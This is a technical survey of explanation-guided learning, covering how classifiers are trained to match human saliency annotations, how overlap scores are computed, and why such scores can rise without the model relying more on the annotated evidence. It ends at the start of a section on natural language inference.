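# Training models to match human saliency annotations, and whether the overlap score can be gamed

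## Annotations, saliency maps and overlap scores

Explanation-guided learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on the correct label for each example and on marks showing which parts of the example justify that label, both provided by humans. For example, a reader might highlight the phrases that make a film review positive, or a radiologist might outline the part of a scan that shows a disease. The training procedure scores how much each word or pixel mattered to the model's output, and adjusts the model until this map of scores resembles the human marks.

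*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports a typical recent result. Its classifier for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, was about as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way, but its saliency maps were more concentrated on clinically relevant regions. This does not prove that the model now uses the same evidence as an expert. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) reason that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then making them match expert knowledge should also bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. If the explanations are not faithful, the maps can improve while the behaviour stays the same.

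### What people mark

A human annotation consists of the words or image regions that people marked, clicked or looked at as evidence for a label. For text, researchers also call it a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets with rationales, from film reviews to full reports of clinical trials, and measured agreement between annotators on six of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking. This agreement is substantial, but some of it may come from the instructions. In one dataset about whether a second sentence follows from a first, annotators of "neutral" pairs could highlight words only in the second. Many rationales are also incomplete. They justify the label but omit other good evidence in the same text, and a model that used the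 omitted evidence would score lower.

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) collected annotations for images by showing online workers a blurred photograph with a question and having them rub the mouse over the regions they needed to sharpen to answer it. Workers who did not know the answer often stopped too soon. For example, when asked to count players, they might uncover two and miss the third. Showing workers the answer beside the blurred photograph worked better. A second group of people, who saw only the resulting partly sharpened photographs, got 78.7% of the questions right, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals.

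Eye tracking records where people look without asking them to mark anything. In *AiR* (2020), 20 paid participants answered questions about images while a tracker recorded their gaze, and the fixations of all participants were combined into one map per question. Viewers agreed closely, scoring 0.895 in *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) on AUC-Judd, which measures how well one map predicts where people looked (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Eye and mouse data still partly differ. According to *Saliency Revisited* (2017), eyes go to faces more than to motion, while mouse movements show the reverse.

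Bounding boxes and segmentation masks record where an object is, not necessarily what people used to recognise it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* that boxes are cheap to collect but include background. Masks from an automatic segmentation model can be completely wrong. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of dogs in which the mask mainly covers the surroundings.

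### Three ways to compute model saliency

Model saliency is a score for each part of the input that is meant to measure how much that part mattered to the model's output. Researchers compute it in three main ways.

Attention weights are the proportions in which a layer of the network mixes information from different positions. They require no extra computation, since the model already computes them. But by the time a layer mixes the positions, each one usually carries information from its neighbours, so a large weight on a word's position doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

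Input gradients measure how much the model's output would change if an input value changed slightly. They describe the model's behaviour only close to the given example, and Ross and colleagues note that they can be uninformatively small when the example lies far from the boundary between two classes. Grad-CAM, a popular variant for images, uses gradients at an inner layer instead. It averages the gradient over each of the layer's feature maps, uses these averages as weights to sum the maps, and sets negative values in the result to zero.

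The third way is perturbation, which removes or alters a part of the input and records the change in the output. This comes closest to measuring how much the output depends on that part, but it is slow because it typically takes one run of the model for every word (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022, *UNIREX*). LIME, a well-known related method, runs the model on many altered copies of an example and fits a simple model to the results.

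Fewer saliency methods suit training, because standard optimisation needs a differentiable saliency score, which favours attention and gradients. A researcher can check the trained model with any method, but the result may depend on the method. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on gradient saliency and examined them with six kinds of saliency map. The gradient-based maps moved together towards the annotated object, while the perturbation-based maps showed smaller and less consistent improvements.

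### Scoring the match

An overlap score is any number that measures how well model saliency matches a human annotation. For example, suppose people marked four words in a ten-word review labeled "positive", and the model's saliency adds up to 1.

| Word | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | absolutely | superb | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
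| Model saliency | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

*Intersection over union (IoU)* needs a yes or no for each word, so we keep only the model's top-ranked words. The top four are "superb", "drags", "absolutely" and "acting". People marked three of these, and the two sets together contain five words, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.60.

*Token F1* uses the same sets. Precision (the share of the model's words that people marked) is 3/4, recall (the share of the words people marked that are in the model's set) is 3/4, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.75. Keeping the top two words instead of four lowers the same map's scores to 0.20 on IoU and 0.33 on F1.

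*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs no cut-off. A standard estimate averages the precision at each marked word's position in the model's ranking. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and, for "is" in eighth place, 4/8, so the average is 0.73. Another score, which Dembinsky and colleagues call Importance Mass, is the total saliency on marked parts, here 0.67.

*Rank correlation* requires human data that grades importance. Suppose the annotators had also ranked their four words, from most to least important, as "superb", "acting", "absolutely", "is". The model's order swaps the middle two. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here it gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders score 1 and reversed orders score −1. For images, Das and colleagues shrink both maps to a 14-by-14 grid and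 correlate the ranks of the cells.

Their results also show why an overlap score means little on its own. Two people's maps correlated at 0.623 on average, and maps from the question-answering models of the time correlated with human maps at about 0.25. A saliency map made without any knowledge of the question reached 0.497, largely because both people's marks and generic saliency cluster near the centre of a photograph. Once the researchers removed the human maps that correlated positively with a central blob, its score fell to −0.063. Overlap scores for text have a similar problem. DeYoung and colleagues gave words random scores and obtained an AUPRC of 0.594 on short commonsense questions, where attention reached only 0.606. On the long clinical reports, random scores reached 0.014.

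### The training objective

The general recipe is one line:

total loss = task loss + λ × alignment loss

The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The alignment loss penalises mismatch between the model's saliency and the human annotation, and λ sets its weight relative to the task loss. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) includes a third term that regularises the explanations, but many methods omit it. From 2007 on, researchers added similar terms to support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, to penalise disagreement with highlighted passages.

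Alignment losses differ in whether they act on marked or unmarked parts. Here, S is the saliency of a part, scaled so that the largest value is 1, and M is the annotation, which is 1 on marked parts and 0 elsewhere.

Some losses reward saliency on marked parts and ignore the rest. Rao and colleagues test one such loss, −(1/|M|) Σ M log S, where |M| is the number of marked parts. In the review above, more than half of this loss comes from "is", because people marked it and the model gave it almost no saliency. The loss would push up the saliency of "is" and leave "drags" alone. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, use a weaker version, which penalizes the model only when the gradient on a marked word is negative. Any positive gradient, however tiny, brings the penalty to zero. They use marked words because it is hard to declare a word in a text completely irrelevant.

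Others penalise saliency on unmarked parts, for instance Σ (1 − M) S². Here "drags" accounts for almost nine tenths of the total. Ross and colleagues penalised squared gradients on unmarked parts only, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant part should be. Their loss discourages sensitivity to the unmarked parts but does not make the model use the marked ones.

A third group of losses does both. The simplest example is the average distance |M − S|, which pulls all marked parts towards equal saliency, including any background inside a box. Rao and colleagues prefer to maximise the share of saliency inside the box, which lets the model concentrate on part of it. Their training loss is the overlap score with the sign reversed, so a better score on new images shows little more than that the optimisation generalised.

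*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) warns that the two terms of the combined loss can pull the model in opposite directions during training, and that methods using such a loss often do no better on the task than training on labels alone.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that the literature had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

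Overlap scores and human ratings both measure plausibility. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked raters which of two sets of highlighted sentences better supported a review's label. The raters preferred the model trained on human highlights for 43.47% of reviews and the other model for 20.48%, and the rest were ties. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither kind of evidence can test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human highlights show what a model *should* use, whereas a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show what went wrong. They add that no explanation is likely to be perfectly faithful, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is.

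The alternative is to change the input and measure how the model's confidence changes. DeYoung and colleagues define two such tests. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when one removes the parts that the explanation ranks as important, and a larger fall suggests a more faithful explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only those parts, and a smaller fall is better. Suppose the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.90 on the full review, 0.45 without the four top-ranked words and 0.85 with only those four. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both would count as good results, with the reservation that a text with words removed is unlike the model's training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available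 tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

Within a single model, one saliency method can agree better with human highlights while another better identifies the words that affect the model's confidence. For a film-review classifier in *ERASER*, attention agreed better with human highlights than LIME did (AUPRC 0.417 against 0.280), but removing the words LIME picked out lowered the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129). This pattern did not hold on the fact-checking data, where LIME scored higher on both measures.

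Reliance is the effect that part of the input has on the model's output, shown by changing that part. It is a property of the model, whereas faithfulness is a property of the explanation. Both can be tested by deleting words and measuring how much the output changes. Deleting the words that the saliency map picked tests the map's faithfulness, while deleting the words that people picked tests whether the model relies on the human evidence. If a model relies on an irrelevant cue, a perfectly faithful map may get a very low overlap score but still be useful because it highlights that cue.

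Gaming is a rise in the overlap score without a matching rise in reliance on the annotated evidence, whether or not anyone intends it. Ghaeini and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a sentence from a children's book contains the name missing from a query, with the name itself as the (simulated) annotation. Adding an alignment loss raised the share of annotated words with a positive gradient from 52.3% to 98.2%. When the researchers deleted those words, the rate at which the network recognised positive examples dropped by 61.8%, against 60.4% for the network trained without the alignment loss. This difference of 1.4 points is very small compared with the 46-point rise in overlap, though the researchers took it as confirmation of their method. With the name deleted, the network trained with the alignment loss still classified 28.5% of the positive sentences as positive. On one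 of their event-detection datasets, alignment training increased the drop more, from 32.6% to 40.9%, so the outcome varies with the task.

Two further checks apply at the training stage. The first replaces the real annotations with control annotations, which are random, inverted or shuffled marks, to test whether the human content of the marks causes a gain. The second uses a planted shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and a model's reliance on it shows up on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, inputs drawn differently from the training data. Experimenters add a shortcut to the training data to test whether alignment training stops the model from using it. Ross and colleagues put a grey patch in a corner of pictures of handwritten digits, with a shade that indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network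 scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with a test score of 96% on pictures without patches.

Dembinsky and colleagues added shortcuts (coloured squares, telltale backgrounds and colour casts) to small pictures of clothing, then compared ways of using the same object masks. Losses that act on saliency raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Using the masks to alter the training pictures, chiefly by showing the network only the object, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in overlap.

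## How overlap can rise while the evidence stays the same

Training lowers the total loss through whichever changes to the model's weights do so most easily. The alignment loss depends on a saliency map, which can change because the model starts to rely on different parts of the input, or because it relies on the same parts in a way that the saliency method scores differently. If a shortcut already keeps the task loss low, the second kind of change does not reduce accuracy. How much the map can change in this way depends on how the researchers compute saliency.

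### Attention over mixed representations

Suppose a text contains two words that affect the model's output: A, which annotators marked, and B, a shortcut. Each has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when someone deletes it. An earlier layer has already mixed them, so that the position of A holds h_A = 0.1A + 0.9B and the position of B holds h_B = B. The output is the sum of the two positions, weighted by attention. After alignment training has moved the attention to A, the output is

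0.95 × (0.1A + 0.9B) + 0.05 × B = 0.095A + 0.905B

The table compares this with the same model when its attention was the other way round.

| | Attention on A | Attention on B | Output lost without A | Output lost without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| After alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

Attention on the annotated word, A, rose by 90 percentage points, but the model's reliance on it rose by only 9, and removing B still has about ten times the effect of removing A. Even this small gain can disappear, because training also adjusts the earlier layer. If the share of A in h_A fell from 10% to about 0.5%, the model would rely on the two words as it did before, even though attention on A would still be 0.95.

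Real networks mix their inputs in a similar way. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward, with an attention layer on top. They rewrote the final score as an attention-weighted sum of the scores that each position would give alone. In a classifier that separated world news from business news, a single position gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, although most words in a news article reveal little about its section. Tutek and Šnajder call this lateral information leakage. Since almost any position was enough to identify the class, randomly shuffling the attention weights lowered this classifier's F1 by only 3.9 points. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers instead of one, the drop was 0.1 points. The effect of shuffling varies, however, and on long hospital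 discharge summaries it lowered F1 by 22.4 points.

None of these networks learned from human annotations, so the results show that gaming is possible, but not that alignment training causes it. Tutek and Šnajder's review of the debate over attention does mention earlier work, though, that deliberately trained attention away from words a model still used. Applying the alignment loss to a single attention head, as in some hate speech classifiers, leaves more room for gaming because the model can still use the shortcut through the other heads.

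Grad-CAM has a similar weakness, because researchers stretch its inner-layer map over the image. This step assumes that each element of an inner feature map mostly carries information from the same position in the image. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) call this the feature alignment assumption in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*. Grad-CAM's formula uses only the chosen layer and those after it, so it doesn't account for how earlier layers moved information. According to Bassi and colleagues, the assumption commonly holds after ordinary training, but networks easily learn to violate it when Grad-CAM maps are part of the loss.

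*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes how classifiers trained on their Grad-CAM maps could end up with maps that showed no saliency on the background, while the background still influenced their decisions. This is closer to direct evidence of gaming than the attention results, because the optimisation itself produced the misleading maps. The paper adds that the problem cannot affect layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through every layer to the pixels. LRP avoids the feature alignment assumption, but it has other limits. In networks with the most common activation function, its simplest version is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, as Bassi and colleagues note, and gradients have their own weakness.

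### Gradients at single points

Since gradients describe a model only close to the given example, they can miss the effect of a large change, such as removing a word or a patch altogether. Consider a model with

output = 0.1a + tanh(10b)

where a is an annotated feature, b is a shortcut, and both equal 1. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1. The gradient is 0.1 for a and 10 × (1 − tanh²(10)), or about 0.00000008, for b, so practically all of the saliency is on the annotated feature. Yet setting b to 0 lowers the output by about 1.0, and setting a to 0 lowers it by only 0.1.

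A penalty on the shortcut's gradient would still penalize this model on examples without the shortcut, because the gradient for b is 10 at b = 0. Changing the function slightly, to tanh(10(b − 0.5)), avoids this. Its gradient is about 0.002 at both b = 0 and b = 1, but its value rises from almost −1 to almost 1 between those points. If b is always 0 or 1 in the training data, the penalty is close to zero on every example, even though the output depends heavily on the shortcut.

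In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a small neural network. They trained it on points with two coordinates and penalised its gradient with respect to the second, which it was supposed to ignore. Near every training point, the boundary between the classes ran almost parallel to the second axis, as the penalty was meant to ensure. But the boundary curved over the whole plane, so the predicted class still depended on the second coordinate. They straightened the boundary by adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, which makes the learned function smoother.

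Heo and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler kind of model, the Gaussian process, which infers a function from data and an assumption about how smooth functions tend to be. If the gradient on the irrelevant feature is zero at every training example, moving that feature by δ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ × α/β. Here α/β is the expected value of 1/θ², where θ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can bend. This lower bound is small only if the length scale is long, meaning the function is very smooth. Researchers can usually make a neural network smoother only in all directions at once, which also limits how sharply it can respond to real evidence. Heo and colleagues therefore favour training on inputs whose irrelevant parts have been perturbed.

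Training can also lower a penalty on raw gradients by shrinking all the gradients together. If every gradient halves, a squared penalty on the parts of the input that annotators left unmarked falls to a quarter, but the share of saliency on those parts stays the same. The alignment loss would improve, but an overlap score that uses shares or ranks would not.

Experiments with larger networks give some indirect support for this concern. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, penalising input gradients produced classifiers that were both accurate and robust to background shortcuts only when the networks were relatively shallow. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also cautions that matching the gradient at a single input point to an annotation mask may not reliably suppress a shortcut, because the explanation may be unusable on out-of-distribution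 data.

### A common shift in the logits

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If all logits rise by the same amount, the extra factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be a function of the input, g(x). Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit. Since g can be any function, a map of logit gradients can take almost any form without changing the classifier's behaviour.

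For example, suppose a sentiment classifier ignores the annotated word A and uses only the shortcut word B, where A and B equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted. Its logits are B for "positive" and −B for "negative", so the gradient of the positive logit is 0 for A and 1 for B. Adding g = 5A − B to both logits gives 5A and 5A − 2B. The gradient of the positive logit is now 5 for A and 0 for B, so the overlap score rises from the worst possible value to the best. The probability stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2B in both versions. With both words present, the probability of "positive" is 0.88. Deleting A leaves it at 0.88, and deleting B lowers it to 0.50.

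A removal test that records logits would confirm the false map, because deleting A lowers the positive logit from 5 to 0 while deleting B does not change it. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that such tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead.

| Saliency method | Can a common shift change the map? |
|---|---|
| Gradient of one class's logit, including standard Grad-CAM | Yes |
| Removal, measured by one class's logit | Yes |
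| Gradient of the class probability or of the task loss | No |
| Integrated Gradients, computed on probabilities | No |
| Removal, measured by the class probability | No |
| Attention weights | No |

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, explain why researchers do not always use probability gradients. They show that with two classes, the gradient of a probability y is y(1 − y) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At 99% confidence this factor is about 0.01, so the map nearly vanishes for the predictions the model is most certain of. They conclude that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, is less prone to this problem, and they conclude that it should use probabilities.

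*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, contrary to that advice, Grad-CAM and related methods performed better on probabilities than on logits. Results for methods based on plain gradients varied considerably between the two, and logits gave better localisation. It also notes that current saliency methods generally don't distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. An overlap score computed from gradients is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which output was used.

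The common shift does not change gradients of the task loss, but other manipulations can. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its gradient in any one input direction can change by as much as 10.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks, trained without human annotations, look orderly at all. They hypothesize that the logits also capture, as a by-product of training, what typical images of each class look like. When they added a training penalty to strengthen this by-product, the gradient maps became clearer. The clearer maps even identified the pixels unimportant to a separate, ordinary network better than that network's own maps did. A saliency map may therefore agree with human annotations partly because it reflects where objects are in the images.

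### The right place but the wrong feature

A saliency map can correctly show where a model's evidence is without showing what the evidence is. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate this with ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A simple network reached 100% accuracy in training and 23% in the test, so it had mostly learned the colours. It classified one zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map for that image highlights the zero, which is also what a person would mark, so an alignment loss would have almost nothing to correct.

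Deleting the marked region would not reveal the problem either, because that removes shape and colour together. A useful test has to change the colour and keep the shape. The same problem can happen in text. If annotators mark the phrase "Spielberg's superb direction" as evidence of a positive review, a model that has only learned that reviews of Spielberg's films tend to be positive can get a good overlap score on that phrase.

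Stammer and colleagues built a harder dataset, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In their introductory example, the true rule is that a scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but all the large cubes in the training images are grey, and no mask can separate a cube from its colour. They propose that a person instead give feedback on a symbolic description of the scene, where they can tell the model never to use colour.

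Bassi and colleagues make the same objection to methods that penalise saliency on the background, and they replace the human mask with the saliency map of a teacher, a network that has not learned the shortcut. On their version of the coloured digits, a student trained to match the teacher's LRP maps reached 98.2% accuracy on OOD data. These maps have a separate score for each colour channel of each pixel, which may be why training on them could correct an error that training on a mask of the digit cannot. The method needs a teacher that already solves the task without the shortcut, so it transfers reliance on the right features from one model to another rather than creating it from human annotations.

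### An explainer fitted to the annotations

In the extreme case, overlap rises although the classifier does not change. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, then freezes their weights. A second, very small network, ExpNet, learns from human rationales to predict which words people would mark. For each word, it receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, with 12 from the word to the position BERT uses for classification and 12 in the opposite direction. It passes them through 16 hidden units and returns one importance score.

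Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. It had a higher token F1 than all thirteen baselines on each task.

| Test task | ExpNet | Best established method | Random marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |

On grammatical acceptability, random marking beat every established method, so ExpNet's margin over those methods overstates its advantage. People marked the hate speech rationales, but a language model wrote the training rationales for the other two tasks, where people annotated only the test sets.

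ExpNet does not change the classifier's prediction on any input, so it does not change how much the classifier relies on each word. The whole gain in overlap comes from predicting human marks better. Mihaila does not claim to have improved the classifier, and defends overlap as more principled than removal tests, arguing that deleting words produces unnatural text and that a model may compensate for a missing word through other pathways. Those difficulties are real, but the evaluation reports only overlap measures, so it does not show whether ExpNet's highlights identify the words that BERT used. Mihaila accepts that the output represents annotators' reasoning patterns rather than ground truth.

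ExpNet completely separates changes to the saliency map from changes to the classifier's decisions. In ordinary alignment training, the classifier is trainable, so some of the weight changes that reduce the alignment loss affect its decisions and others affect mainly its saliency map. The overlap score does not measure the proportion of each.

### When overlap does constrain reliance

In a simple linear model, saliency and reliance can be the same number. If the output is a weighted sum of the input values, and a word's saliency is its weight times its value, then deleting the word lowers the output by that same amount. Moving saliency to the annotated words must therefore also move reliance to them. The closer a model and its saliency method are to this case, the better overlap is as evidence that the model relies on those words.

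For attention, this means each position must mainly carry information about its own word. If h_A were A and h_B were B in the first example, the output would be 0.95A + 0.05B, and attention would equal reliance. Tutek and Šnajder encouraged this by penalising the distance between each position's content and the representation of its own word. On single sentences from film reviews, shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 by 18.0 points instead of 5.0, while performance with the original weights fell only from 84.2 to 83.5. They say this makes attention more faithful but by no means foolproof. Models that pass only selected words to the classifier go further, since the classifier has no access to the rest.

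If the saliency method uses gradients, the model's output must vary smoothly between the actual input and the same input without the feature, or the method must measure the full change in output between the two. The method should also explain probabilities or differences between logits, so that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the saliency map. It must cover every path through which a part of the input can affect the output, and the alignment loss must be able to change the weights that produce the prediction.

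Whether alignment training discourages a shortcut depends as much on the annotation as on the method. The shortcut has to lie outside the marked region, or the annotation has to describe something finer than a region, such as colour or shape. The weight λ must also be large enough for the alignment loss to offset the reduction in task loss from using the shortcut. Bassi and colleagues note that, for penalties on background saliency, tuning this weight requires real or simulated out-of-distribution data. Researchers who have such data can measure the model's reliance on the shortcut directly.

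## Sentiment and inference models trained on annotated words

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used one alignment loss to train the same kind of network on two collections of sentences. On one collection, the trained attention pointed to the words the network used. On the other, people preferred the trained attention, but it was still a poor guide to those words.

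The task was to predict how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", the network is told that "I" is the source and "my collaborator" is the target, and it has to predict a positive attitude. The annotated word is "respect". The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) that read each sentence in both directions, with an attention layer on top. Its representation of each word could therefore include information from the other words, so it could game the loss by putting attention on "respect" while using information from elsewhere in the sentence.

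The alignment loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

alignment loss = Σ A(i) log(A(i)/Â(i))

Here Â(i) is the network's attention on word i, and A(i) is the target, which splits a total of 1 equally among the annotated words. For pairs with no relation, the target is equal attention on every word. Zhong and colleagues set λ to 0.3 on their first attempt and kept it there, so that careful tuning could not explain the gains.

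The MPQA corpus marks positive, neutral and negative attitudes in news text, and its annotations average more than four words. GFBF (short for "good for, bad for") marks whether one thing helps or harms another, and its annotations average fewer than two words. Both corpora are small, and each training run used about 2,450 related pairs from MPQA or 700 from GFBF. Training the attention on the annotations improved performance on both corpora, and by more than training the network to predict the annotations as a second task.

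| Task | Ordinary attention | Annotations as a second task | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA, some pairs unrelated (F-score) | 32.7 | 34.9 | 37.6 |
| MPQA, all pairs related (accuracy) | 62.4 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| GFBF, some pairs unrelated (F-score) | 60.4 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| GFBF, all pairs related (accuracy) | 80.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

### Finding the most influential word

Zhong and colleagues checked the attention against the network's behaviour by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder and recording how far the confidence in the predicted label fell. The most influential word is the one whose replacement causes the largest fall. *Probes-needed* is that word's rank when the words are sorted from most to least attention, and *mass-needed* is the total attention on the words ranked above it. Lower values are better for both.

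In the ten-word film review used earlier to illustrate overlap scores, suppose that masking "acting" lowers the model's confidence most. The words "superb" (0.40), "drags" (0.20) and "absolutely" (0.15) receive more attention than "acting", so probes-needed is 4 and mass-needed is 0.75.

The same measures work for plausibility if one looks for the annotated word instead. On GFBF, both kinds of score improved greatly. The figures for the most influential word cover correct predictions.

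| GFBF | Untrained attention | 100 annotations | All annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes to an annotated word | 8.00 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Probes to the most influential word | 8.46 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Mass to the most influential word | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Attention had become a much more faithful explanation, but this does not show that the network relied more on the annotated words. Zhong and colleagues identified the most influential word separately in each network and do not report whether it changed. Before training, the annotated word and the most influential word had similar average ranks, as we would expect if they were often the same word. If so, the loss may have moved attention to words the network was already using. In one sentence about socialized medicine hurting Medicare, attention moved from the target to "hurt". The first 100 annotations also produced nearly all the improvement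 in attention but only about 2.5 points of performance, so the two did not rise together.

On MPQA, raters compared the two attention maps for sentences that both networks had classified correctly. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, and the rest were ties. Yet finding the most influential word with the trained attention took 16.98 probes and 0.688 of the attention mass. Zhong and colleagues don't give these figures for untrained attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether training made the attention more faithful or less.

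They put chance at a mass-needed of 0.5 and conclude that the trained attention did worse than a random baseline. But 0.5 is right only if attention is almost equal across words. When a few words hold most of the attention, a word picked at random usually ranks below them, so chance is above 0.5. In the film review, the average mass-needed over all ten words is 0.74. A value of 0.688 may therefore be no worse than chance, though the map is little help to someone who has to check 17 words. The 0.78 for untrained attention on GFBF, which they call systematically wrong, may also be no worse than chance.

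### Do long annotations explain the failure?

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the MPQA annotations contain redundant words. In the phrase "dissatisfaction over", for example, the network may not need "over", but the target gives it half the attention.

The KL loss penalises attention that concentrates on one decisive word. Suppose people marked four words in a 20-word sentence, and the network puts 97% of its attention on one of them and 1% on each of the other three. The loss is 2.08. Spreading attention evenly over the whole sentence would give a lower loss, 1.61.

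But this cannot be the whole explanation. If attention had focused on the annotated phrase and the phrase contained the most influential word, finding that word would usually have taken only a few probes. It took 17 on average, which suggests that the word was often outside the phrase, or that attention did not focus on the phrase in new sentences.

Long phrases could also mislead the test. If several words express the same attitude, masking one of them may hardly change the network's confidence, and an unrelated word may appear the most influential. Masking the whole phrase would have shown whether the network relied on it. Shortening the MPQA annotations and training again would have tested the explanation more directly than comparing the two corpora, which also differ in their labels and difficulty.

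The experiment also lacked control annotations. A network trained to attend to random words might have gained some of the same 5 to 8 points. Performance rose by similar amounts on both corpora, so the gains were not evidence that attention was faithful on only one of them.

### Deeper networks and plausible attention

In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (January 2025), Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues compared three ways to make an LSTM's attention more plausible. Regularisation penalised attention for being spread over many words, semi-supervision trained it to match a map built by simple rules, and supervision trained it on human annotations. They tested all three on sentence pairs, restaurant reviews and the hate speech dataset HateXplain.

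The rules favoured nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the annotated words in the sentence pairs. On the restaurant reviews, the rule-based map raised agreement with human annotations more than training on the annotations did, although the map's weights came from how often annotators had marked each word. Penalising spread-out attention, which needs no annotations, also raised the overlap score. When the penalty was too strong, it produced absurd maps. For one pair about children on a rug, attention in the first sentence concentrated on "with".

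Training on human annotations lowered classification performance on the sentence pairs. Nguyen and colleagues blame the annotation instructions, which led people not to mark words that appeared in both sentences. A network may well need those words to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

The number of layers mattered more than the choice of method. With three or five LSTM layers instead of one, attention agreed less with the annotations whichever method the researchers used. They suggest that deeper layers discard the information attention needs to tell words apart, so they doubt that attention can be plausible in deep transformers such as BERT.

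Other researchers had already obtained high overlap in transformers, though. One possible reason for the difference is that Nguyen and colleagues used a λ of at most 0.1 and applied their loss for human annotations to a rescaled copy of the attention scores, not to the weights used for prediction. They measured only plausibility, so their results don't show whether any of the three methods changed which words the network relied on.

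### Natural language inference

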